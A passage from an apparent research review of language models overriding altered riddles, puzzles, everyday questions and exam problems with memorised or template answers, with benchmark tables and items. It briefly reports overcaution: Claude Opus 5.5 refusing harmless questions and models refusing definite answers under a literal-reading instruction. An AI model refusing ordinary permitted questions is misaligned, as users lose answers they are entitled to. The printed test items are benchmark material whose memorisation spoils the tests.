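Scores on the recast questions are surprisingly low. GPT-4o got 48% of these easy questions wrong even in unfamiliar wording, compared with 67% of the altered puzzles. By this measure, most of its failures on the altered puzzles would have happened without the familiar wording. But some of the recast failures may also be overrides, because a story about football fans who convert when they meet still has a lot in common with the chameleon puzzle.

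Malek and colleagues also checked the models' written solutions to the 97 altered puzzles for context corruption, in which material from the original puzzle carries over. They found it in 76 of GPT-4o's solutions, 38 of o1's and 34 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Of these, 31 from GPT-4o, 22 from o1 and 20 from Gemini 2.5 Pro had the wrong answer and were almost exactly the solution to the original puzzle.

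The chameleon puzzle shows how this happens. The usual proof uses the remainder when the number of purple chameleons plus twice the number of yellow ones is divided by three. No meeting can change this remainder. In the original puzzle it starts at 1, but it would be 0 if all the chameleons were the same colour, so they can never all become purple, yellow or the third colour.

In the altered version, with 15 purple chameleons, the remainder starts at 0. There are now 47 chameleons, so the remainder would be 2 if all were purple, 1 if all were yellow and 0 if all were maroon. The proof therefore rules out all purple and all yellow, but not all maroon. At this point o1 answered yes, although a matching remainder doesn't prove that the chameleons can all become maroon.

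Gemini 1.5 Pro also started on the old proof. It then took the remainder of 47 divided by 3 to be 1 instead of 2, and concluded that no single colour was possible. The immediate cause of the wrong answer was this arithmetic mistake, but the altered puzzle doesn't need the old proof.

Most wrong answers contained borrowed material of this kind. Combining the counts with the scores gives 63 of 78 wrong answers for GPT-4o, 32 of 39 for o1 and 30 of 36 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures suggest a much larger role for the original puzzle than the recast comparison does. The recast comparison probably underestimates that role where the new story still resembles the old one, while the count of borrowed material probably overestimates it, because a model can borrow a step and then fail for an unrelated reason.

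### Riddles that models can recite

If memorised answers cause the errors, a model should do worst on the altered versions of the riddles it knows best. To test this, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. They scored each continuation against the real ending from 0 to 1, based on the longest sequence of words the two shared, and counted a score of at least 0.8 as nearly word for word.

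| Model | Originals recited nearly word for word | Originals solved | Altered versions solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
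| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

Models that recited more riddles also solved more of the originals. The three models that recited the fewest each solved slightly more than half of the altered versions, while five of the other six solved fewer than half.

A comparison between nine models can mislead, because they differ in many other ways. Fascendini and colleagues therefore also analysed individual riddles, using a statistical model that accounted for differences in the language models' overall ability and the riddles' difficulty. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of solving the original were 1.43 times as high, and its odds of solving the altered version 0.76 times as high. For a riddle that a model would otherwise get right half the time, these odds correspond to success rates of 59% on the original and 43% on the altered version.

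This is good evidence that memorisation contributes to the errors, because a general lack of ability would lower both scores. However, the evidence is correlational, and very famous riddles may also have the most distinctive wording. That wording might lead a model to treat the question as a trick even if it had not memorised the answer.

Memorising a riddle doesn't always lead to an override. Gemini 3.1 Pro recited as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but solved 86.0% of the altered versions, compared with 34.6% for Opus. Gemini looked for a trick in about 3% of its answers to altered riddles, while every other model did so in more than a third. The study doesn't explain this difference.

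### How people do

Fascendini and colleagues also gave riddles from the same set to 100 adults, who each answered three originals and three altered versions on paper with no time limit. The adults answered 80.5% of the altered versions and 50.5% of the originals correctly. They looked for a trick in 11.6% of their answers to altered riddles, compared with 49.7% for the models.

The human scores show that the altered riddles make sense and that most people can answer them, but not that people are better than models at resisting a memorised answer. The participants solved only half of the original riddles, so most of them probably didn't know the answers, and the researchers excluded eight responses from participants who had already heard the riddle. People who don't know the original answer have nothing to override. A fairer comparison would test people who know the riddles by heart, and they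 might do considerably worse.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also state that people do much better than models on their altered puzzles, but they report no human scores.

### Could the model be correcting a typing error?

People often misquote riddles. Someone who asks how a cowboy could leave on Monday may well have misremembered the riddle, so a helpful reader might answer the question the writer probably meant. On this view, many apparent overrides are sensible guesses about what the user wants.

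The recast versions and the human scores can't show whether a model is reciting a memorised answer or correcting what looks like a typing error. Either kind of model would do better on recast questions, because an unfamiliar question neither prompts a memorised answer nor looks like a misquotation. Most of the people in the riddle experiment probably didn't know the originals, so they had no reason to suspect a misquotation.

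Yan and colleagues tested the objection more directly. They told the models that the questions were guaranteed to be correct and should be taken literally. If the models had been deliberately correcting typing errors, this should have removed most of the fall in scores, but scores on the altered questions rose by only about five points on average. o1's score rose from 30% to 41%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 23% to 26%.

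However, the instruction lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original questions from 82% to 44%. Yan and colleagues found that models often interpreted wording too strictly. When asked whether a game was fair, for example, a model might treat the meaning of "fair" as unclear and refuse to give a definite answer.

Stronger hints helped more. Adding five other altered questions and their answers to the prompt raised the scores of nine of the models by an average of 10 points. Adding the original version of the question and its answer instead, with an instruction to be literal, raised scores by 12.5 points. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used a longer prompt that told models to read the problem twice, avoid memorised solutions and make no assumptions about missing information. It raised the scores of five small open models by 4.7 to 10.1 points. None of these prompts brought scores on altered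 questions close to those on the originals.

The objection is more convincing for questions that have no solution. Puzzles nearly always have answers, so a reader who finds one that can't be solved has good reason to suspect a mistake. RoR-Bench has 32 such text questions, including one about finding a ball of a different weight with an inaccurate balance. Without help, none of the models scored above 15% on them. Adding the instruction to be literal and one example of an unsolvable question raised GPT-4.5's score from 13% to 58%, but DeepSeek-R1's only from 3% to 11%. GPT-4.5 could evidently recognise many of these questions as unsolvable once the prompt showed that this was a possible answer.

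The models' own explanations also suggest more than one cause. In one of the altered puzzles from Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, three ants are on the corners of a triangle, and the question is how likely two of them are to collide. In the original, each ant picks a direction at random and the answer is 3/4. The altered version reads "All the ants randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they never collide. One model explained that it was interpreting this as "randomly pick a direction", and answered 3/4. The odd wording looks like a mistake, and the model openly corrected it.

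Other explanations from models don't fit well with the objection that they took the changed detail for a typing error. In another puzzle, four people and their supplies weigh 290 kg and must cross a river. Malek and colleagues raised the boat's limit from 100 kg to 300 kg, so everyone can cross at once. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added up the weights and noted that the total was within the limit. It then wrote that they couldn't all go at once "because the boat can only carry 300kg", and answered that they needed five crossings. If it had taken 300 for a typing error, it would have planned for a limit of 100 kg, but one of its trips carried 170 kg. It used the new number and still produced the back-and-forth trips of the original solution.

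Another altered puzzle has two ducks in front of a chicken, two behind it and one to its left. There are five ducks, but o1 answered three, the answer to the original puzzle, and explained that the chicken was really one of the ducks, nicknamed "Chicken". In the rabbit puzzle described earlier, Jang and colleagues found that the model dismissed the literal reading of "permanently infertile" as trivial. That looks more like assuming that a puzzle must be difficult than like correcting a mistake.

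A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, so these examples are only suggestive. But together with the small effect of the literal instruction, they make it unlikely that deliberate correction explains most of the errors. A weaker version of the objection could still be right, because training on many misquoted riddles may have taught models to give little weight to a changed word without considering whether it was a mistake. A model that suspects a misquotation could avoid the problem by saying so or by answering both versions.

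### Newer models

Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, and scores have risen since. *Misguided Attention* (cpldcpu, 2024) is a public GitHub collection of dozens of altered puzzles, started in May 2024. In one, a runaway trolley is heading towards five people who are already dead, and the question is whether to divert it towards one living person. In another, a man and a sheep must cross a river in a boat that can carry them both. By January 2025, cpldcpu reported that models had improved consistently, especially after o1 introduced extended thinking.

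The newest scores come from the *GPT vs Opus frontier model reasoning benchmark report* (2026), which used a homemade test of 94 short questions, including modified riddles. In May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 all got 92 or 93 right, at settings from medium to maximum effort. Only four questions caused any errors, and none of them was a modified classic riddle.

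GPT-5.4 got 93 of these 94 questions right at a high effort setting, but it had solved only 43.3% of the altered riddles from Fascendini and colleagues without extended thinking. The two tests used different questions, so the effort setting may not fully explain the gap. The homemade test is also weak evidence because each model answered each question only once, and the marking changed after the first results to accept more answers.

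The altered puzzles in *Misguided Attention* are public, so models trained since 2024 could have been trained on them and on discussions of the right answers. A newer model might then answer correctly because it had memorised the altered version too. The retrained reading systems of 2017 had a similar weakness, since they learned to handle one kind of distracting sentence but failed when its position changed. New alterations avoid this problem for a while, as do questions that don't come from a famous puzzle. The one question that GPT-5.4 missed was of the second kind, and its answer advised walking to the car wash.

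## Everyday questions with an unstated condition

In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. All four advised walking, which would leave the car at home. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that the post drew 943 comments on the discussion site Hacker News. The company Opper AI then put the question to 53 models. According to Li and colleagues, 42 of them recommended walking when asked once, and only five answered correctly every time when asked ten times.

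The template here is a type of question rather than one famous text like the cowboy riddle. There is no original for a model to recite, so the check has to use an ordinary question of the same type, such as the one about a trip for coffee. The objection about typing errors doesn't apply, because the question doesn't look like a misquotation of anything.

The user doesn't state that the car has to be brought along, so a model that answers wrongly may have given this condition too little weight or never inferred it. Missing knowledge is a less likely cause. Jo asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times, and it recommended walking every time. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, the model corrected itself in 95% of cases. The follow-up was a strong hint, but the model evidently already had the information that a car wash needs a car.

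### How far the condition moves the answer

The experiment in the first section, which compared a trip to a car wash with a trip for coffee, covered 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The seven models wrote nothing before answering, so the results describe their immediate preferences. The table gives each model's log-odds of walking at 10 metres (positive numbers favour walking) and the shortest distance at which it favoured driving.

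| Model | Coffee, 10 m | Car wash, 10 m | Favours driving for coffee from | Favours driving to the car wash from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | never | 3 km |
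| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

The need for the car lowers each model's curve, but the curve still changes with distance. The curves for the two trips correlated at 0.80 to 0.97, and Qwen3-32B still preferred to walk to a car wash a kilometre away. GPT-OSS-20B preferred walking for coffee even at 100 kilometres, which suggests that the scores include some general preference for the word "walk". That preference should affect both trips about equally, so comparing them is more reliable than using either score alone.

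GPT-OSS-120B was the only model to favour driving to the car wash from the start, because its preference for walking was already weak without the condition. The condition lowered its log-odds of walking by 2.5 on average, about as much as in GPT-OSS-20B (2.0) and Qwen3.5-27B (2.4). When the question was about a tyre shop 80 metres away, GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving in only four of six phrasings.

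An earlier version of the paper reported that the distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much influence as the purpose of the trip. In the revised version, the ratio ranges from 0.5 to 38, depending on the model and on what replaces the tested words, and Li and colleagues now treat it only as a rough ranking.

Most models took some other conditions into account instead of following the shortcut. In one variation, a cheaper business couldn't provide the service the user needed, and five of six models chose the right business at every price. In another, the user had to bring home a large purchase, and four of six models chose the workable option at every distance.

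### Which conditions models miss

Li and colleagues assembled 500 questions to compare more kinds of condition, and had 14 models answer each one ten times. Of these, 142 are basic scenarios, each with an unstated condition of one of five kinds.

| Kind of condition | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Presence: something must be at the destination | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% |
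| Procedure: a step or time limit rules the option out | The shop has already closed | 81.7% |
| Scope: the business doesn't offer the service | A petrol station won't repair tyres | 83.9% |
| Capability: the chosen means can't do the job | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity: something needed for the plan is missing | Nobody can drive on a flat tyre | 93.3% |

Presence conditions were clearly the hardest, though models varied widely, from 29.4% for Llama 4 Scout to 91.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They may be harder because nothing in the car-wash question draws attention to where the car is, whereas the word "sofa" already suggests something too heavy to carry.

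Models also did better when the misleading cue was weaker. Across 19 scenarios, average accuracy was 70.0% with a strong cue, 76.1% with a medium one and 84.3% with a weak one. In the car-wash scenario, however, the weak cue puts the car wash about two miles away. Many people would drive that far for coffee too, so a model can get the right answer from the template. The higher accuracy therefore may not show that models notice the unstated condition more often when the cue is weaker.

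### Asking the question without its condition

A model that answers "drive" may have taken the car into account, or it may tend to choose the more demanding action whenever a question sounds like a trick. A second question without the condition helps to separate these explanations. In the set of 500, for example, the car-wash question has a counterpart about collecting a gift card from the car-wash counter, where the right answer is to walk, and a model that answers "drive" to both has overcorrected.

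Many of these counterparts were poor matches because they changed more than the condition. In a sample of 100 pairs, the two questions differed in length by ten words on average. Li and colleagues therefore built 100 stricter pairs, called CORE-100, in which the two questions differ in one fact and by no more than two words in length. Five people rated each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four raters preferred one action when the condition applied and at least four preferred the other when it didn't. Two other people checked that only the intended fact had changed.

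The final set excludes 41 of the 141 candidate scenarios. Some depended on disputable conditions. One relied on the false premise that household bleach can't chlorinate a swimming pool, and another on the premise that jewellers don't replace watch batteries, though many do. The car-wash scenario with the gift card also failed the ratings.

Ten models then answered each version seven times by choosing between two named actions. Call the action that the condition requires, such as driving, the constrained action. Let p_A be how often a model chooses it when the condition applies, and p_R how often it chooses it when the condition has been removed. Selectivity is the difference:

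S = p_A − p_R

Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on the two versions:

(p_A + (1 − p_R)) / 2 = (1 + S) / 2

A model that always answers "drive" has p_A = 1 and p_R = 1. It would score 100% on a test made only of questions like the car wash one, but its selectivity is 0 and its balanced accuracy is 50%. A model that always answers "walk" has the same selectivity and balanced accuracy.

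Claude Opus 4.6 chose the constrained action every time the condition applied, so p_A is 1.00 and a one-sided test would give it a perfect score. But it chose the same action 18% of the time when the condition was missing. Its selectivity is therefore 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82, and its balanced accuracy is (1.00 + 0.82) / 2 = 91%. Judged by its most frequent answer to each version, Opus switched actions correctly in 81 of the 100 pairs and chose the constrained action for both versions in the other 19.

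| Model | p_A | p_R | Selectivity | Rank by p_A | Rank by selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 | 2= | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 | 2= | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 | 1 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.987 | 0.192 | 0.795 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.940 | 0.226 | 0.714 | 6 | 6 |
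| Qwen3-32B | 0.901 | 0.249 | 0.652 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.874 | 0.237 | 0.637 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 | 7 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 10 | 10 |

One-sided accuracy was higher than balanced accuracy for all ten models. The gap was largest for GPT-5.4, which scored 91.6% on one-sided accuracy and 80.5% on balanced accuracy. Under paired scoring, Opus fell from first place to fourth and DeepSeek R1 rose from fifth to second. The order among the top few models is uncertain, since a difference of 0.03 in selectivity amounts to about three pairs out of 100. Their lead over Llama 4 Scout is much too large to be due to chance.

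The human raters had a selectivity of 0.87, about the same as the best model. Their score is inflated because their own ratings were used to choose which pairs stayed in the set. They also chose the constrained action about 10% of the time when nothing required it, so some of what counts as overcorrection in the models is a preference that a minority of people share.

Presence conditions were again the hardest. Models chose the action the unstated condition required in 73% of presence questions, compared with 92% to nearly 100% for the other four kinds. GPT-5.4 scored 47% and Llama 4 Scout 28%, while Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all of them right. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted, models said "drive" 46% of the time on average. Overcorrection was about equally common for all five kinds of condition, so a general preference for one action can't explain the difference.

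Li and colleagues also tested versions that stated the condition. Like a recast version, this tests whether a model can use the condition, but it keeps the familiar wording. Accuracy rose from 80% to 97% for Llama 4 Scout and from 87% to 98% for GPT-OSS-120B. Adding an irrelevant clause of similar length made almost no difference. These models could evidently apply the condition, and mostly went wrong when they had to infer it.

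In daily life the two errors are rarely equally serious. Driving 50 metres to collect a gift card wastes a little petrol, but walking to a car wash wastes the whole trip. Someone building an assistant might reasonably accept some overcorrection to reduce missed conditions. Selectivity is not weighted by the seriousness of each error. It measures only how much the condition affects the answer, which is the relevant quantity in a test for shortcut overrides.

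Paired questions also partly guard against models having memorised answers to the test itself, which is a risk with the now famous car-wash question, as it is with public riddles. A model that had learned only to answer "drive" would do badly on the question about the gift card, and that error would itself be a shortcut override.

The judge can overcorrect as well. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers whose correctness was known. When the grading instructions described the condition for both versions of a question, GPT-5.4 marked as wrong 95 of the 96 correct answers to versions without the condition. It made no mistakes when the instructions gave only the question, the correct answer and the response. The judge for the set of 500 questions also saw a description of the condition, or a note that it had been removed, and it agreed with human graders less often on questions without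 the condition than on questions with it. The CORE-100 scores avoid this problem because a simple program identified which action the model had chosen.

### Tests without matched pairs

Other tests of everyday reasoning include only questions whose obvious answer is wrong. Tang (2026) wrote 100 such questions for *BrainBench*, five in each of 20 categories, and tested eight Claude and GPT models on them. In one, a boat needs repairs at a dock 100 metres along the shore, and the user asks whether to walk or sail. In another, the internet connection is down, and the user asks whether to search online for help or phone the provider.

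Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking scored highest, at 80.3%, and GPT-4o scored 39.7%. Average accuracy was lowest, at 40.0%, on questions where an object has to travel with the person and on those about what someone can see from a particular place. The best model answered 74.0% of questions correctly on every attempt, and it answered some others correctly only some of the time. Tang describes ten attempts per question but also gives a total of 300 responses per model, and the published percentages fit three attempts rather than ten.

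BrainBench has no matched pairs, so a model that always chose the car or boat would get the walk-or-drive questions right without considering why the vehicle was needed. All eight models always got the same three of the 100 questions wrong. The models may share a weakness, or the questions may be flawed. Formal human scores could help to decide between these explanations, but Tang didn't collect them.

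*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* describes a larger test of 1,145 impossible requests, such as refuelling an electric car at a petrol station or carrying water in a slotted spoon. The requests include prices, distances or schedules that could prompt a model to calculate. To succeed, a model must point out the impossibility and not supply a plan. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, at 54.8%, and eight of the 12 models scored below 30%.

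These scores provide little evidence of how often models fail in ordinary use. The researchers kept requests that a strong reasoning model had failed and rewrote those it had recognised as impossible. More importantly, every request in the test is impossible. A model that objected to every request with a plausible explanation could score very well, and the test has no feasible requests to show whether a model also objects to those.

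The researchers also examined responses in which a model noticed the problem but went along with the request anyway. GLM-5.1 did this in 44.0% of all its responses. The researchers gave four models the same cases again, either pointing out the problem or asking directly about the relevant fact, and more than 90% of the answers were correct. They conclude that the models' commonsense knowledge was suppressed, not absent. But they had chosen cases in which the model had already noticed the problem, so a high score was to be expected. The result doesn't show whether models have the necessary knowledge when they overlook the problem completely, as Opus 4.7 did in 31.1% of its responses and DeepSeek R1 in 59.7%.

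### Prompts that seem to fix the error

Jo tried several additions to the prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.5, asking the car-wash question 20 times with each. Telling the model to act as an expert adviser left its score at 0%. Adding a user profile, which included the car's make and its location in the driveway, raised the score to 30%. The STAR framework, which people use to prepare for job interviews, raised it to 85%. It made the model write down the situation, task, action and result in that order.

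STAR seems to have helped by leading the model to describe the task in terms of the car. The model did this in all 17 correct responses, for example by describing the task as getting the car to the car wash, whereas in the three wrong ones it described the task in terms of the person. Once the model has written that the car must get to the car wash, it is likely to go on to recommend driving.

The order of reasoning and answer seems to matter. A second study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered correctly 100 times out of 100 with STAR alone. Jo then placed the same instructions inside a prompt of more than 60 lines from a real interview-coaching product, and the model scored 0% with one user profile and 30% with another. The longer prompt included an instruction to lead with specifics. In one response from a separate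 trial, the model began by recommending walking, worked through the STAR steps, and then noted that the user had to drive. The study did not test Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so the perfect score can't be divided between the framework and the newer model.

Both studies used a single question whose answer is "drive", so a prompt that made the model recommend driving everywhere would have scored 100%. The task descriptions make that unlikely for STAR, but only a matched question, such as the one about the gift card, could rule it out. The prompt tests in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* have the same weakness. Telling two models to check whether a request was feasible, or warning them that it might not be, substantially raised their scores on impossible requests, but the researchers didn't measure whether the models also began to reject feasible ones.

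The results are much less encouraging under paired scoring. Li and colleagues tested three prompts on four models, asking them to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, or to break the goal into steps. After a correction for the number of comparisons, the only clear improvement in selectivity among the twelve combinations of prompt and model was a gain of 0.04 for DeepSeek R1 when asked to break the goal into steps. Selectivity fell in six of the twelve.

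A fourth prompt was an instruction to imagine that the most prominent object or place in the question was unavailable. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1's accuracy hardly changed when the condition applied, but it chose the constrained action 31 percentage points more often when the condition was missing, so its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. Tests that included only questions where the condition applied would have missed this harm.

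A total score can mislead even when a test includes both kinds of question. Asking Llama 4 Scout to list the necessary conditions raised its score on the set of 500 from 51.2% to 57.8%, counting only questions it answered correctly all ten times. But its score on basic questions with a condition fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. The total rose because its score on questions without the condition rose from 28.4% to 58.2%. The prompt was meant to help the model notice conditions, but it made the model worse at noticing them and less likely to overcorrect.

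These results don't refute Jo's, because the four models in the paired experiment already chose the constrained action 87% to 100% of the time when it was correct, and prompts could improve little on that. Sonnet 4.5, in contrast, started at zero on the one question it was given. Still, GPT-5.4 got more than half of the presence questions wrong, and none of the three prompts raised its accuracy on questions with a condition by more than 0.4 points.

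### Easy questions in late 2026

The most recent evidence on simple questions comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study that tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. Of these, 228 are text only and 316 include a picture. The questions form 136 groups of four, each with one original and three variants that change details such as names or layout.

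The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. Their average score fell to 86% when they had to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each. Kelly and colleagues estimated this score from six attempts per question. For each question, they calculated the chance that four attempts drawn from the six would all be right, then multiplied the chances for the four questions. If a model makes one mistake in six attempts on one question and none on the others, five of the 15 possible draws for that question avoid the mistake, so the group scores one third.

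The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on whole groups. If its mistakes were scattered at random, it would get all 16 answers in a group right only about 70% of the time. The higher score means its mistakes cluster on a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% on single attempts and 63.0% on whole groups, partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions.

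As in the other tests, the researchers chose only questions that at least one model in a panel of earlier models had got wrong. The panel included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so this selection lowers their scores in particular (84.5% and 71.3%) and exaggerates the progress made by newer models. People working without tools got 90.8% of the original questions right, although the researchers had dropped any original that fewer than three out of four people had solved.

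Few of the errors seem to be shortcut overrides. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, for example by miscounting objects. In about 8%, the model answered the familiar version of a changed question or accepted a false premise. Kelly and colleagues don't give the 8% figure separately for text questions or split it into overrides and false premises.

Their figures do limit the possible share of overrides. Errors that didn't come from misreading a picture make up 27% of the total. Even if all of the 8% fell among them, and all were overrides, overrides would account for at most 30% of those errors. The true share is probably lower, because a model can also accept a false premise about a picture or an invented event without following any template.

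The 8% is approximate because Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models tested, assigned the labels after reading one wrong answer for each question that a model had failed. These errors make up less than 1% of all answers, right and wrong, from the 18 models. That isn't the rate at which models give memorised answers to altered questions, because most of the 544 questions have no familiar version.

The four versions in a group also aren't matched pairs in the sense used here, because Kelly and colleagues didn't design them so that a familiar answer would be right for one and wrong for another. The scores therefore can't show whether a model that avoids the trap has overcorrected. CORE-100 could test for this, but its published results, from July 2026, include none of the 18 models in the main comparison.

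## Altered exam questions in mathematics and medicine

Exam questions in mathematics and medicine are closer than riddles to the work people give models, but they are also harder, which makes shortcut overrides more difficult to identify. A model may fail an altered question because it reused a familiar answer or method, because the change made the question harder, or because its answers vary from one attempt to the next.

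### Changed numbers and irrelevant clauses

GSM8K is a collection of more than 8,000 school arithmetic problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made 50 new versions of each of 100 of these problems by changing the names and numbers. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 scored higher on the original questions than the middle of their range on the new versions, which suggests that some original questions had leaked into the training data. The difference was negligible for GPT-4o.

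Changing only the numbers in a question is a weak test for overrides because the familiar method still works, so a model that had memorised the method would get the new version right. An override would mean giving the original answer despite the new numbers, and a lower average score doesn't show whether the model did this.

Scores also varied between the 50 sets of questions, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B, a small Google model. Much of this could be chance. If a model had an 80% chance of solving each question, its best and worst scores across 50 sets of 100 questions would typically differ by about 18 points.

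Mirzadeh and colleagues also added irrelevant clauses to problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Such clauses lowered scores for every model tested, in one case by more than 65%.

This error is nearly the reverse of the one in the cowboy riddle, because the model gave a new detail too much weight rather than too little. The added clause doesn't change the correct answer, so a model that ignored it and recited the original solution would have been right. The model may have been following a broader habit, since such remarks in arithmetic problems often do call for subtraction, but the scores don't distinguish that habit from simple distraction.

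### Edits that make the familiar method fail

A better test changes the problem so that the original method gives a wrong answer. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) starts from 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection from American high-school competitions. Twelve PhD students edited each problem in two ways, staying close to the original wording but changing the answer each time. The original method still solves one version, called simple, but not the other, called hard.

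In one original problem, ten people sit around a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give presentations. The question is how likely the three are to have consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 ways to choose three in a row, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a specific order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The three must therefore still be in a row, with the second presenter in the middle. If they are in a row, the probability that the second presenter has the middle seat is 1/3, so the answer is 1/36.

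Claude 3.5 Sonnet reasoned that the new condition meant all three sat in a row, and answered 1/12. Over 20 attempts it was right half the time, and 30% of its mistakes were of this kind. The answer fits the original question, but someone who had never seen the original could make the same mistake.

The table gives scores for seven of the 18 models. The last column counts the wrong answers to hard edits that exactly matched the answer to the original problem.

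| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit | Wrong answers matching the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% | 9 of 60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% | 10 of 61 |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% | 5 of 77 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88.2% | 82.8% | 67.0% | 13 of 92 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77.8% | 77.4% | 56.6% | 11 of 121 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% | 14 of 169 |
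| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% | 13 of 171 |

All 18 models scored between 5 and 32 points lower on the hard edits than on the originals. But the hard edits are designed to require more advanced mathematics, so these drops reflect the added difficulty as well as any overrides. MATH-Perturb has no recast versions, which could have helped separate the two effects.

Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors by hand and estimated that 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's came from keeping the original problem's assumptions, method or goal. With a sample of 20, the true share for o1-mini could plausibly be from about 20% to 60%. At 40%, this would account for about 24 of o1-mini's 60 errors. But o1-mini solved 44 fewer hard edits than originals, so the added difficulty of the edits would explain a large part of the drop.

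Far fewer wrong answers matched the original answer exactly, between 3% and 16% depending on the model. This count misses cases in which a model reuses part of the old problem but reaches a new wrong answer. For example, one hard edit asks for the smallest whole number that satisfies an equation, which is 10, whereas its original asks for every solution. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini gave both 10 and 13, as if the question still asked for every solution. The count may also include coincidences, because wrong answers to the simple edits matched the original answer up to 8% of the time.

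MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in mathematics, shows that memorising problems needn't lead to overrides. It solved 32.3% of the original problems from MATH's public training set, but only 5.2% of those from the test set. On simple edits of the training problems its score fell to 7.3%, so it had almost certainly memorised many of the originals. Yet only 13 of its 258 wrong answers to simple edits, across both sets, repeated the answer to the original problem.

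Huang and colleagues also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt. On the hard edits, o1-mini then solved 24 problems it had previously missed and missed 24 it had previously solved. They attribute the new errors to the misleading example, but some would have occurred anyway because the model's answers vary between attempts. A comparison with an unrelated example is more informative, and it shows that the original solution helped more than it misled. o1-mini scored 78.5% with the original problem in the prompt and 76.0% with a random one from the same subject. Of the 15 models in this comparison, 14 did better on the hard edits with the original.

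### Evidence against memorisation

Earlier research on Minerva, a Google model trained to predict mathematical and scientific text, found little sign of memorisation. For *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) randomly chose 20 MATH problems that the version with 62 billion weights had solved, then changed either the wording or the numbers. The model's accuracy on the original and edited problems was correlated, and was not clearly higher on the originals.

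The researchers chose problems that Minerva had already solved, which makes this result somewhat stronger. Some of those successes were probably lucky, so scores on new versions should fall slightly even without memorisation. But 20 problems are too few to rule out a modest effect. The edits also kept the original method, so the result is evidence against memorised answers but doesn't show what Minerva would have done if the familiar method had stopped working.

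Two other checks also found little evidence of memorisation. Lewkowycz and colleagues took the 100 problems that Minerva had solved most consistently and searched the mathematical web pages it was trained on for matching text. They read the 250 closest passages and found none of the 100 problems. When they discarded generated solutions that closely resembled the official ones, accuracy on MATH barely changed.

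New exams provide another kind of evidence, because a model can't have memorised questions written after its training. Lewkowycz and colleagues gave Minerva Poland's national high-school mathematics exam. The version with 62 billion weights scored 57%, the same as the students' national average in 2021, and the largest version scored 65%.

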